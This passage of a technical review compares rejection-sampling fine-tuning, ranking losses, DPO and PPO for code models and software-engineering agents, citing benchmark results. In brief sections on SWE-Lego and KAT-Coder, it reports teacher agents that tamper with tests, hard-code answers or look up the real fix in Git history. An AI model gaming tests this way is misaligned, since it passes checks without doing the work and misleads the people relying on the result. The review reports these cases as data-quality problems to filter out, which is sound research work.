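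This is a bias only relative to the logarithmic objective that Yao and colleagues start from. Pooling gives exactly the gradient of the average pass rate, which plain REINFORCE also maximises, and Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any rescaling to the plain average. So a comparison between RFT and PPO can depend on how the developer averaged the passing programs, which has little to do with reinforcement learning.

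### The policy that PPO aims at

The KL-regularised objective behind DPO has a known best policy, which multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales them. With a pass/fail reward and a reference model whose pass rate is $p_0$, the best policy has a pass rate of

$$p^* = \frac{p_0\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-p_0+p_0\,e^{1/\beta}}.$$

For $p_0 = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, $e^{1/\beta}$ is about 7.39 and $p^*$ is 0.74/(0.90 + 0.74), or about 0.45. Every passing program becomes 4.5 times as likely, and every failing one keeps 61% of its probability. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) emphasises that all correct answers get the same factor. The optimum therefore preserves their relative probabilities, and any answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero.

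Rejection sampling in its older statistical sense, which also keeps some failures, can produce the same distribution. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) restates the general result for image and molecule generators. If 10 of 100 programs from the reference model pass, the developer keeps those 10 and a random 13.5% of the 90 failures, or about 12, which again gives a pass rate of 0.45.

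As $\beta$ shrinks, fewer failures survive. At $\beta = 0.1$ the pass rate is already above 99.9%, and in the limit the best policy is the reference model conditioned on passing:

$$\pi_{\text{pass}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{p_0} \ \text{ if } y \text{ passes, and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that, of all policies that always pass, the one closest to the reference model is the reference model conditioned on passing. Passing programs sampled from the reference model are draws from this distribution, so RFT fits it by maximum likelihood. PPO with a small $\beta$ and RFT on the reference model's samples therefore have the same target policy.

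Dymetman also shows that the effect of $\beta$ depends on the reference model. A target pass rate of 90% requires a $\beta$ of 0.23 if the reference model passes 10% of the time, but 0.45 if it passes half the time. Two PPO runs with the same $\beta$ may therefore have quite different target pass rates.

Removing duplicates, as Yuan and colleagues did in their work on school mathematics, makes RFT fit a flatter distribution than the conditioned policy. Anil and colleagues calculate that keeping one copy of each duplicate amounts to adding a reward for rarity.

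### Two ways to miss the same target

If the model can represent the conditioned policy exactly, both methods have the same best solution, though training may not reach it. If it can't, the two methods approximate the policy differently. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher et al., 2025) explains the difference by the direction of the KL divergence. RFT minimises the forward divergence, $\text{KL}(\text{target}\,\|\,\pi)$, which heavily penalises a policy for giving too little probability to any program the target contains. KL-regularised reinforcement learning minimises the reverse divergence, $\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{target})$, which penalises the policy for writing programs the target lacks but penalises omissions less.

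Dymetman computed an example small enough to enumerate. The model writes strings of three symbols from the set {0, 1, 2}, and a string passes if its first and last symbols match. The model chooses each symbol based only on the previous one, so it can't check the rule. Its starting pass rate is 0.35. The best forward fit, which is what RFT would reach with unlimited samples, raises this to only 0.39. Reinforcement learning with $\beta = 0.1$ raises it to nearly 1, but the model then writes 000 in 97% of cases and almost never writes the other eight correct strings. Dymetman found that gradient training with a small $\beta$ collapsed even when the model could use both earlier symbols and so could represent the conditioned policy.

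The example suggests that PPO should do better on pass@1 and RFT on pass@k when k is large. Kruszewski and colleagues found this pattern when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments. GRPO without a KL penalty had a much higher pass@1 than the starting model, but the starting model overtook it by pass@16. The highest pass@256 came from a method whose objective was closer to the forward divergence. This supports the explanation for proofs, although the comparison did not include RFT. Kruszewski and colleagues leave code generation to future work.

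Davis and Recht argue that, for a flexible enough model, the choice of objective doesn't change the maximum, because every version is highest when all the probability is on correct answers. This is compatible with Dymetman's example. A network can easily put all the probability on correct answers by memorising one working program per problem. RFT trains the network to reproduce the reference model's whole range of working programs, which is much harder.

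RAFT lies between the two. Yao and colleagues describe it as expectation-maximisation, a statistical procedure that alternates between estimating something unobserved and refitting the model. For code, each round samples programs from the current policy, conditioned on passing the tests, and then fine-tunes the policy on them. If one round fitted the conditioned policy perfectly, the next would change nothing. In practice the fit is imperfect, so the next round starts from a policy that is better but can still improve. With very small rounds, RAFT becomes the policy-gradient method described above.

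This also means RAFT can lose variety. Suppose each program has its own adjustable score (a logit), and two working programs have probabilities of 0.06 and 0.04 while everything else fails. A policy-gradient step raises the first program's score in proportion to 0.054 and the second's in proportion to 0.036, so the gap between them grows even though both are correct. A developer who wants the variety of RFT has to keep sampling from the reference model, and loses the benefit of fresh samples.

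### Stale samples

When the samples come from an older policy $\pi_0$, RFT no longer follows the gradient of the pass rate, but it still raises a lower bound on it. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, derive the bound from earlier work in robotics and control, and *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a short version. Let $u = \pi/\pi_0$ be the factor by which a program's probability has changed since sampling. Because $u \ge 1 + \log u$ for every positive $u$,

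$$p = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[R(y)\,u(y)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[R(y)\,(1+\log u(y))\big].$$

Apart from constants, the right-hand side is the log-likelihood that RFT maximises. The derivation assumes that the new policy produces only outputs that the old policy could also have produced.

The bound equals the true pass rate as long as the policy hasn't moved. Suppose the old pass rate was 0.1 and training makes every passing program twice as likely. The true pass rate is then 0.2 and the bound is 0.17. If every passing program becomes ten times as likely, the true pass rate is 1 but the bound is only 0.33. The fine-tuning loss becomes a worse guide to the pass rate the further the policy moves.

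The exact gradient weights each passing program by $u$, while RFT gives them all a weight of 1. Qin and Springenberg put an importance weight back into the fine-tuning loss, which tightens the bound, and RAFT++ uses PPO's probability ratio for the same purpose. Xiong and colleagues warn that these weights can make the gradient very noisy when the two policies are far apart, so RAFT++ also clips them. The correction also favours programs whose probability has already grown, which brings back some of the concentration that ordinary RFT avoids.

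### Problems with no passing candidate

Reweighting can't help with a problem on which every sample failed. The chance that at least one of $n$ independent samples passes is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each sample passes with probability $p = 0.01$, the chance of getting at least one passing program is 8% with 8 samples and 85% with 192. For $p = 0.001$, it is only about 17% even with 192 samples. A problem that does yield passing programs may still yield far too few to show the range of solutions in the conditioned policy. With $p = 0.01$, 192 samples contain an average of 1.9 passing programs.

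PPO has the same limit when its reward is pass or fail. Davis and Recht point out that no policy-gradient method can make progress if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer. In RRTF, the teacher supplies correct answers when the model can't. PPO can also learn from programs that pass only some of the tests if its rewards are graded.

Online training also benefits from a policy that improves during the search. A run that draws 8 samples per problem in each of 24 epochs draws 192 samples per problem. An offline developer can draw the same number at the start, but all of them come from the initial policy. If training on other problems raises $p$ from 0.01 to 0.05 halfway through the online run, each later batch of 8 has a 34% chance of containing a passing sample instead of 8%. Offline training would capture part of this gain if the developer drew new samples from the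 updated policy a few times. The size of the gain depends on how much training on one problem helps with others, which none of these formulas describe because each treats a single problem in isolation.

### Does DPO allow worse solutions than PPO?

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) give a more direct argument for PPO in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* Given a fixed set of preference pairs, a developer can train a reward model on them and then run PPO against it, or run DPO on the pairs directly. Their Theorem 4.1 states that every policy PPO can reach also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot reach some of the policies that minimise the DPO loss.

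The proof of the first half uses the same link between rewards and policies that Rafailov and colleagues used to derive DPO. Writing the reward in terms of its best policy turns the reward model's training loss into the DPO loss, so the two losses have the same minimum. So if a reward model minimises its loss, its best policy minimises the DPO loss.

For the second half, Xu and colleagues use an example with three possible answers and a single pair, in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$.

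| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One DPO solution | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ the probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1+(b/a)^\beta)$. The loss is at its minimum whenever $b = 0$ and $a$ is positive, even if the policy puts 90% of its probability on $y_3$, an answer that was never compared with another. PPO can't put probability on $y_3$ because the reference model gives $y_3$ zero probability, so the KL penalty would be infinite.

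The example depends on that exact zero, but a language model normally gives every program a nonzero probability. If the reference model gave $y_3$ a probability of 0.001, a reward model trained on the single pair could assign $y_3$ any reward, including one high enough to make PPO choose it. More generally, when the reference model gives every program a nonzero probability, any DPO solution that does the same is the best policy for some reward function that fits the pairs equally well. The theorem's strict gap then disappears, unless something restricts the reward models.

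In practice, PPO probably has an advantage over offline training. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy and colleagues, 2026) argues that when checking an answer is easier than producing one, a simple reward model is enough, and reinforcement learning needs less data than offline training because it searches only among policies that are best for some simple reward model. PPO also samples from its own policy, so its KL penalty acts on answers missing from the training data as soon as the policy starts to produce them. In a small synthetic test by Xu and colleagues, DPO raised the probability of one such answer from 0.11 to 0.23, whereas the KL penalty kept PPO from exploiting similar errors in its reward model.

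Tests provide a ground-truth reward, and Xu and colleagues note that a developer who has one doesn't need a reward model. The theorem's assumption of a reward learned from limited pairs then no longer holds, and even its first half, that PPO's solutions are also DPO solutions, can fail. With rewards of 1 and 0, PPO's best policy separates a passing program from a failing one by exactly 1 on DPO's scale. For the same $\beta$, the DPO loss on that pair is $\log(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.31, and DPO can always reduce it further by making the failing program rarer. PPO's solutions become DPO solutions again only as $\beta$ approaches zero and the failing program disappears.

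The danger remains for DPO, however, because training on a fixed set of pairs never runs $y_3$ against the tests. PPO can test $y_3$ once it samples it, and lowers its probability if it fails. In theory, exact tests therefore make PPO safer but don't help offline DPO. A developer can correct this by sampling new programs from the DPO-trained model, testing them and building new pairs from them, which takes sampling time but requires no critic.

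### Ranking losses and the cross-entropy term

A pure ranking loss does even less to stop the model from favouring unseen programs. In the three-answer example, probabilities of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.97 would reduce RRHF's ranking term to zero if the answers were equally long, whereas DPO would still push $y_2$ down relative to $y_1$.

The cross-entropy term, which is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the best answer, removes this freedom in the example. It equals $-\log a$ and reaches its minimum only when $a = 1$, which is PPO's solution. At the DPO solution where $a = 0.1$, it is 2.3.

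The limit is looser for real programs. If every training target passes and the policy's fine-tuning loss, measured per program rather than per token, exceeds its lowest possible value by $\varepsilon$, then the policy's pass rate on that problem is at least $e^{-\varepsilon}$. In Dymetman's three-symbol example, the forward fit has an excess of 1.02, which guarantees a pass rate of at least 0.36, and the actual rate is 0.39. But the excess adds up over tokens. If a problem has one 50-token target and each token has a 90% probability under the policy, the whole program has a probability of about 0.5%. The loss is the same whether the other 99.5% is on correct variants or wrong programs. At 99% per token, the target's probability rises to about 60%.

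A low fine-tuning loss therefore rules out a large shift to wrong programs only when the policy has nearly memorised a single passing target or learned to spread its probability over many passing ones. RRTF has one teacher program per problem, so the guarantee requires the policy to have nearly memorised that program, and the program must pass the tests. Even a perfect fit covers only the training problems. Neither the ranking term nor the cross-entropy term directly constrains the policy on a new problem, so its pass rate there depends on what the network has learned from the training problems.

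## Reports of models trained this way

Developers have built strong code models by ranking or selecting tested candidates, from Huawei's PanGu-Coder2 in 2023 to the software-engineering agents of 2025 and 2026. Their reports show that this method works, but not that it works better than PPO, because none of them compares the two on the same model. Some reports include comparisons that help separate the effect of the tests from that of copying a stronger model.

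### PanGu-Coder2

Shen and colleagues applied the RRTF loss to StarCoder, an openly released code model with 15 billion parameters. They trained it on their 68,000 rewritten problems for six epochs (passes over the data), with 512 examples per update, using only the code from each answer. They searched the training problems for overlap with HumanEval and found none.

Pass@1 on HumanEval rose from 33.6% to 61.6%, estimated from 200 samples per problem. Greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, gave 62.2%. The most useful comparison is with WizardCoder, which another group built from StarCoder using only supervised fine-tuning. WizardCoder's training problems came from the same rewriting technique, and OpenAI models wrote the answers.

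| Benchmark | StarCoder | WizardCoder | PanGu-Coder2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, pass@1 | 33.6% | 57.3% | 61.6% |
| HumanEval, pass@10 | 45.8% | 73.3% | 79.6% |
| HumanEval, pass@100 | 79.8% | 90.5% | 91.8% |
| HumanEval, greedy | 32.9% | 59.8% | 62.2% |
| CoderEval, greedy | 37.8% | 33.5% | 38.3% |
| LeetCode, greedy (easy/medium/hard solved) | 18/13/2 | 29/22/7 | 32/30/10 |

PanGu-Coder2 outscores StarCoder by 28 points with one attempt per problem, but by only 12 points with a hundred. StarCoder could already solve four in five problems within a hundred attempts. Much of the effect of training was therefore to make the model find those solutions in fewer attempts.

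CoderEval has 230 functions from real Python projects, and many of them depend on code elsewhere in the project. PanGu-Coder2 solved 88 and its base model, StarCoder, solved 87. The training nearly doubled the HumanEval score but added only one function on CoderEval, probably because the training problems asked for self-contained functions like those in HumanEval. WizardCoder, a supervised fine-tune of StarCoder, solved only 77, so PanGu-Coder2 avoided the loss that supervised fine-tuning caused.

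The LeetCode results are more encouraging. Shen and colleagues collected 300 problems published after July 2022, too late to be in StarCoder's original training data. PanGu-Coder2 solved 72, WizardCoder 58 and StarCoder 33.

Shen and colleagues also trained on smaller sets. Greedy pass@1 on HumanEval was 51.2% with 18,000 problems, 53.7% with 38,000 and 62.2% with 68,000, and they concluded that more data helps. However, the smallest run used 8 examples per update and the other two about 512, judging by their updates per epoch (about 2,250, 74 and 132), so only the 8.5-point gain from 38,000 to 68,000 problems compares runs with the same batch size. They also tested on HumanEval throughout training, so they may have picked the checkpoint that happened to score best on it.

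### How much of the gain came from ranking

Shen and colleagues did not train a model with PPO, or one on the same teacher answers without the ranking loss. Much of their improvement could have come from imitating the teacher, since imitation took StarCoder from 33.6% to 57.3% in WizardCoder. That leaves about four points for the ranking loss and the other differences between the two projects, including the problems, teachers and prompts.

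Even PanGu-Coder2's lead over WizardCoder is uncertain. With greedy decoding, PanGu-Coder2 solved 102 of the 164 HumanEval problems and WizardCoder solved 98. Each solved some problems that the other missed, 21 for PanGu-Coder2 and 17 for WizardCoder. Two equally good models would split those 38 problems at least this unevenly about 63% of the time. Shen and colleagues also found that rounding PanGu-Coder2's weights to 8 bits to save memory raised its score from 102 problems to 106. Rounding isn't normally expected to improve a model, but this gain was as large as the lead over WizardCoder.

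HumanEval scores have also become a poor guide to the abilities developers now want from code models. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) compares ten open base models with the versions their developers later trained to work as agents. The base models' HumanEval scores had a rank correlation of −0.39 with the trained versions' scores on repairing real software. With ten pairs, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance, but scores on a test of completing code inside a repository had a correlation of 0.83 for the same models.

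### From programs to trajectories

A software-engineering agent works inside a real code repository. It reads files, runs commands, edits code and runs tests, often over dozens of turns, and then submits its changes. For such an agent, a candidate is a trajectory, the full record of its actions and the outputs it received. Selection and fine-tuning work as they do for single programs, except that the tests run on the repository as the agent left it and the fine-tuning loss excludes command outputs.

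Most groups report results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from GitHub issues in 12 Python projects. An agent resolves a task if the tests that exposed the bug now pass and the tests that passed before still do.

These scores need more caution than they once did. Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) that OpenAI said in February 2026 the benchmark had lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. Until September 2025, the benchmark's software images could also contain the real fix in the repository's Git history, where an agent could look it up. Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Lego* that one of their models scored 57.6% with the history exposed and 52.6% without it, a larger difference than many training methods make. Comparisons within one report are safer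 than comparisons between reports. One percentage point is only five tasks, so small gaps mean little unless the developers repeated the evaluation.

### Copying a stronger model's successes

SWE-Lego, a project led by Huawei, tested how far supervised fine-tuning could go without reinforcement learning. Tao and colleagues assembled 32,000 tasks, partly from real pull requests and partly by inserting bugs into working code. Their teacher was Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model with 480 billion parameters, which resolved about 30% of 100 sampled tasks. Training on its trajectories raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 7.6% to 42.2% and a 32-billion-parameter one from 23.2% to 52.6%. For the larger model, 25.6 of the 29.4 points came from the trajectories themselves. The rest came from leaving actions that caused errors out of the loss and from training on shorter, easier trajectories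 first.

The best training set for the smaller model was not simply the set of passing trajectories:

| Trajectories used | Number | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|
| All that passed | 14,600 | 40.4% |
| Passed, minus low-quality ones | 14,100 | 41.0% |
| The same, plus failed ones that found the right files | 18,100 | 42.2% |

In some of the low-quality trajectories, the teacher had changed the tests. The teacher had also sometimes read the fix in the Git history. A test filter cannot catch this because the resulting patch is correct, so Tao and colleagues removed the later commits before the teacher started. The improvements in the table are three and six tasks, too few to establish much on their own, but they suggest that passing the tests is a rough measure of how much a model can learn from a trajectory.

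*SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) started from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model that resolved 6.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Two teacher models, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, attempted each task between 3 and 12 times. Supervised training on passing trajectories raised the Qwen model's score to 57.8%.

Part of this came from dropping tasks the teachers always solved or always failed. Without that step, the score was 54.2%. Tasks the teachers always failed supply no passing trajectories anyway, so the benefit must come from removing the easy ones. This fits Yao and colleagues' argument that equal sampling fills the training set with easy problems.

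Models trained this way usually learn from a stronger teacher model. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, list eight other trained agents, six of which learned from a stronger model. Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Next*, trained models of 7 and 14 billion parameters on 3,700 successful trajectories from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini. In all these cases, the student's improvement reflects both the selection of trajectories with tests and the teacher's existing ability.

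### What the test filter adds

One can separate the two by training a student on trajectories in which the teacher failed. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues at JetBrains did this in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026). They took 5,000 passing and 5,000 failing trajectories from a public collection and fine-tuned the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model on different combinations of them. They evaluated each trained model seven times.

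| Training data | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.0% |
| 5,000 failing | 28.5% |
| 5,000 passing and 5,000 failing | 28.5% |
| 5,000 passing | 30.9% |
| Both, with harmful steps in the failing ones masked | 32.2% |
| Both, with harmful steps masked throughout | 29.4% |

Training on the teacher's failing trajectories raised the score by 21.5 points, compared with 23.9 points for training on its passing ones, so the test filter accounted for about 2.4 points of the gain and the teacher for the rest. The filter's effect is probably real, because three models trained on failing trajectories scored between 27.7% and 29.1%, all below the 30.9% from passing trajectories. However, the 30.9% figure comes from a single training run.

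The result makes sense for a student that starts at 7%. The student has to learn to search a repository, call the tools correctly and reproduce a bug, and a failing trajectory can show all of this before it goes wrong. Slinko and colleagues analysed 20 trajectories by hand and found that at most 24% of the steps in the failing ones were mistakes.

Their own method, step rejection, is meant to keep the useful steps from failing trajectories. Another language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, labels each step as good, unnecessary or harmful. The harmful steps stay in the student's context, but the loss leaves them out, so the student can learn to recover from a mistake without learning to make it. This gave the best result, 1.3 points above training on passing trajectories alone.

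The size of that advantage is doubtful. Two models trained with different random seeds differed by 1.1 points on average, and step rejection also used twice as many trajectories as the passing-only run. In a cleaner test with only failing trajectories and several training runs, masking added 1.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 1.8). Claude also labelled steps poorly, finding only 28% of the harmful ones among 444 that people had labelled. Applying its labels to the passing trajectories as well lowered the score to 29.4%, so masking can evidently remove useful training signal.

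These experiments make it more plausible that most of PanGu-Coder2's improvement came from the teacher's answers. However, a student that already writes reasonable functions has less to learn from failures than one that can barely operate its tools.

### Selecting from the model's own trajectories

Without a teacher, a model can learn only from what it manages to do itself, which is closer to PPO's setting. Golubev and colleagues, at Nebius, ran a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model ten times on each of 7,249 tasks. About 9% of the runs passed, and one epoch of fine-tuning on these 6,548 trajectories raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 11.4% to 20.5%. The starting model's main weakness was badly formatted commands, and the researchers left such commands out of the loss, so much of the gain probably came from learning to use the tools properly.

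Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, obtained a similar gain with far fewer trajectories. The team, at ByteDance Seed, used the company's 36-billion-parameter Seed-OSS model. They removed tasks the model already solved in all five trials and selected 500 of its trajectories that passed the tests. Training the model on these trajectories raised its score from 28.0% to 36.6%.

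They then added a filter based on rubrics, which are written criteria for good work. At each turn, the policy proposes several actions and a second model, acting as a judge, scores them on four criteria:

- following a recommended workflow, such as reproducing the bug before fixing it
- gathering useful information
- planning from what the agent has already learned
- avoiding errors and loops

The agent carries out the highest-scoring action, and the finished trajectory enters the training set only if it also passes the tests. With the training set still at 500 trajectories, choosing among three actions per turn gave 39.3%, and choosing among five gave 42.6%. When the judge instead compared stretches of five or seven turns, the scores were 40.5% and 40.2%. The model trained with five candidate actions per turn averaged 32.0 turns, compared with 35.2 for the model trained with the test filter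 alone.

The rubric-based filter reintroduces a reward model, the judge, into a procedure meant to work without one. Unusually for a reward model, the judge is given the correct patch when it chooses trajectories, so the chosen trajectories contain information that neither the policy nor the tests supply. In the main experiment, the judge was also the stronger model, resolving 43% of the benchmark by itself.

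Huang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a policy stronger than the judge. They added 500 trajectories from Claude Opus 4 to the model's earlier supervised training, which raised its starting score from 28% to 48%. Selection by tests alone then gave 46.8%, and the rubrics gave 50.6%. Huang and colleagues treat the drop under test-only selection as ordinary fluctuation, and a difference of six tasks is too small to show harm. But the first model had gained 8.6 points from the same procedure, so the benefit of selecting from a model's own trajectories may run out quickly as the model improves.

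Adding 500 trajectories from Claude, the teacher, raised the score by 20 points, while adding 500 of the model's own raised it by 8.6. This comparison is rough because the model's own trajectories were limited to 20 turns and were added at a later stage of training.

### What online learning adds afterwards

Golubev and colleagues further trained the model they had trained by selection, using DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.5% to 35.7%. A second stage that allowed longer trajectories raised the score to 39.0%. Problems with that benchmark don't explain the improvement, because the model also improved on tasks from May 2025 in SWE-rebench, a regularly updated benchmark. It scored 22.5% there after selection, 36.5% after the first DAPO stage and 35.0% after the second.

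The two methods did not get equal effort, which weakens the apparent win for online reinforcement learning. Selection used one round of sampling and 50 updates. Reinforcement learning ran for more than 100 iterations, each with ten new trajectories for between 100 and 300 problems, or over 100,000 trajectories in total. Several rounds of RAFT would have been a fairer comparison.

The gain was smaller for models that had already been trained with a strong teacher. Reinforcement learning based on GRPO raised SWE-Master's supervised model from 57.8% to 61.4%, and a 4-billion-parameter version from 27.6% to 33.4%.

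Song and colleagues also let each of the larger models make eight attempts and had another model pick the most promising one by predicting the test results. The supervised model then scored 70.2% and the reinforcement-learning model 70.8%, which narrowed the gap from 18 tasks to three. Most of the online gain therefore came from tasks that the supervised model could solve within eight attempts and the reinforcement-learning model solved on the first. In the Nebius results, by contrast, the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in ten attempts rose from 43.0% after selection to 54.6% after the first online stage. This may be because the Nebius model had no teacher and so had more solutions left to discover.

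DeepSWE and SWE-Lego both start from Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters. DeepSWE, an agent trained in 2025 by reinforcement learning without a critic or a teacher, scored 42.2%. SWE-Lego scored 52.6% with supervised fine-tuning alone, in an evaluation without access to the Git history. The cheaper training method scored higher, but SWE-Lego learned from a 480-billion-parameter teacher, so the gap is better evidence about the value of a good teacher than about reinforcement learning.

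Online training was also easy to destabilize. Early in SWE-Master's run, about 20% of trajectories ended without a submission because the agent kept writing and revising tests until it ran out of turns or tokens. These trajectories received no reward, although 24.3% of them had fixed the issue, and training eventually collapsed. Song and colleagues solved this by testing the unfinished work and giving it half the normal reward if it passed. A selection method with the same mistake would have lost some good training examples, but the error could not have built up from one update to the next.

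### Current practice

Song and colleagues describe supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning as the typical recipe for software-engineering agents. How much selection a model needs before reinforcement learning depends on how often it already succeeds. In *CodeScout*, Sutawika, Soni and colleagues (2026) trained models to find the files and functions that a fix would have to change, scoring their answers against the real fix instead of with tests. They trained models with 4 and 14 billion parameters directly with reinforcement learning. A 1.7-billion-parameter model scored close to zero, so it would have had almost no rewarded attempts to learn from. They first fine-tuned it on 4,000 perfect trajectories from the trained 14-billion-parameter model, then used reinforcement learning.

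A strong agent can skip this step. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes further training of Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, using only reinforcement learning on 1,700 tasks. The reward was the fraction of target checks that passed, or zero if the agent broke anything that had worked before. Performance improved on five independent benchmarks, including three released after the training data was collected. On one of the benchmarks, most of the original model's failures had been near misses, where a graded reward can help most.

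KAT-Coder-V2.5, a coding agent offered as an online service, was trained with both selection and PPO. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) calls filtering by final test success alone misleading, because some passing trajectories hard-code answers or tamper with tests, while some failing ones contain good diagnosis and repair. The developers therefore also score how the agent explored the repository, located the fault and checked its work.

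For tasks that the model never solves, the team adds hints about what to inspect, without revealing the solution. This raises the pass rate on these tasks from zero to roughly 20%, which provides passing candidates to select from. The model then writes a new trajectory that leads to the verified patch without the hints, so that the training data contains no information an agent would lack in real use.

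For the online stage, the team chose PPO with a critic over GRPO for three reasons. Agent software often splits one session into several training samples with different beginnings, for example when it summarises a long history, so it is hard to decide which samples GRPO should compare. A critic also makes it possible to penalise a single bad tool call instead of the whole trajectory. And during training, the critic can be given information that the policy doesn't get, such as the final test results, which makes its predictions more accurate. None of these reasons applies to a model that writes one short function and stops, which is the case for which Shen and colleagues proposed replacing PPO with ranking.

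The KAT-Coder team's experience also bears on PPO's reputation for being hard to train. While developing the previous version, the team saw frequent crashes and slow progress, blamed the reinforcement-learning algorithm, and spent a lot of effort tuning it. An audit then found that about 16% of early trajectories contained a test-environment failure, such as a timeout or a wrong verdict. After the team reduced that share to below 2%, training collapsed about a tenth as often.

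## Direct comparisons with PPO on dialogue and programming contests

The claim that ranking can match PPO comes from Yuan and colleagues' experiment on chat models, which found RRHF about as good as PPO at making replies helpful and harmless. Xu and colleagues later found that PPO did better than ranking on dialogue. They also compared PPO with DPO on programming contests, using tests as the reward, and PPO clearly won with their larger models. However, they tried neither ranking nor selection on code, and PPO's lead depended on a few training settings.

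### RRHF and PPO on dialogue

Yuan and colleagues used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, in which people chose the better of two replies in each conversation. A reward model trained on the same data scored replies during training and at evaluation. They started with LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and two versions of Alpaca, which is LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions.

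| Starting model | Reward before | After PPO | After RRHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | −1.89 | −1.62 | −1.34 |
| Alpaca | −1.18 | −1.03 | −1.03 |
| Alpaca, also fine-tuned on the preferred replies | −1.46 | −1.25 | −1.19 |

RRHF generated the candidates for these runs with a form of beam search. When it used the same random sampling as PPO, it reached −0.96 on Alpaca.

Human judges compared 100 pairs of replies from the two trained Alpaca models. RRHF won 27, PPO won 25, and 48 were ties. With only 52 decided pairs, RRHF's true share of wins could be from about 38% to 66%. The judges gave the same verdict on only 57.7% of the pairs they shared. The two methods may be equally good, or either may be moderately better.

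Two features of the set-up favoured RRHF. Yuan and colleagues took PPO's settings from an open-source library, where they had been chosen for a different model. RRHF also learned from six replies per prompt, two of which came from the dataset, whereas PPO learned only from its own samples. RRHF's lead over PPO came mostly from this extra data. When RRHF had only the model's own samples, its reward was −1.08, slightly below PPO's. In a smaller experiment on writing positive film reviews, RRHF scored 0.861 against PPO's 0.796, but only 0.799 without the dataset's own texts.

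Other comparisons from 2023 suggest that PPO baselines were often weak at the time. *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested a related ranking method, PRO, on the same dialogue data. Reinforcement learning raised the supervised model's reward only from 48.83 to 48.93, while RRHF reached 52.25. With a third reply to each prompt, written by Alpaca, reinforcement learning scored 57.28 and RRHF scored 55.39. When ChatGPT wrote the third reply instead, RRHF scored 63.12 and reinforcement learning scored 58.65.

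In the RAFT experiments, Dong and colleagues trained their PPO baseline with low-rank adaptation, which updates a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. They also left PPO's sampling settings at their defaults because changing them seemed to break the estimate of the KL penalty.

### The reversal

Xu and colleagues repeated the dialogue comparison with Llama 2, again with 7 billion parameters. They measured the results with a reward model not used in training, and asked GPT-4 to compare each model's replies to 100 prompts with the supervised model's.

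| Method | Reward | Wins / ties / losses against the supervised model |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.532 | – |
| RRHF | 0.523 | 29 / 37 / 34 |
| PRO | 0.529 | 34 / 33 / 33 |
| DPO | 0.611 | 53 / 31 / 16 |
| Iterated DPO | 0.678 | 54 / 33 / 13 |
| PPO | 0.718 | 58 / 29 / 13 |

Iterated DPO samples new replies from the model in each round and labels them with a reward model. It came fairly close to PPO. Human judges preferred PPO's reply in 38 cases and iterated DPO's in 33, with 29 ties.

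RRHF did no better than the supervised model it started from. Even the most basic version of PPO that Xu and colleagues ran scored 0.706, so careful tuning of PPO doesn't explain this. The candidate replies RRHF ranked may be a better explanation. Xu and colleagues report training settings for DPO and PPO but not for RRHF. If they gave RRHF only the two replies in the dataset, its poor result is unsurprising, because Yuan and colleagues had found that training on those replies alone lowered Alpaca's reward from −1.18 to −1.31. The reversal is therefore strong evidence against ranking a fixed set of other people's replies, but weaker evidence against ranking good samples from the model itself.

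Fresh samples also greatly improved DPO on SafeRLHF, a dataset Xu and colleagues used to train models to put safety before helpfulness. Starting from a model fine-tuned on general instructions, DPO gave safe replies 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning the model on the dataset's safe replies first raised this to 71.8%, and dropping pairs in which both replies were unsafe raised it to 80.8%. Four rounds of iterated DPO, which uses fresh samples, raised it to 99.9%. PPO reached 99.5% without the extra fine-tuning, and its replies were much more helpful than iterated DPO's, scoring 1.69 against −2.96 on a scale where zero is the helpfulness of an existing safety-trained model.

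### PPO and DPO on programming contests

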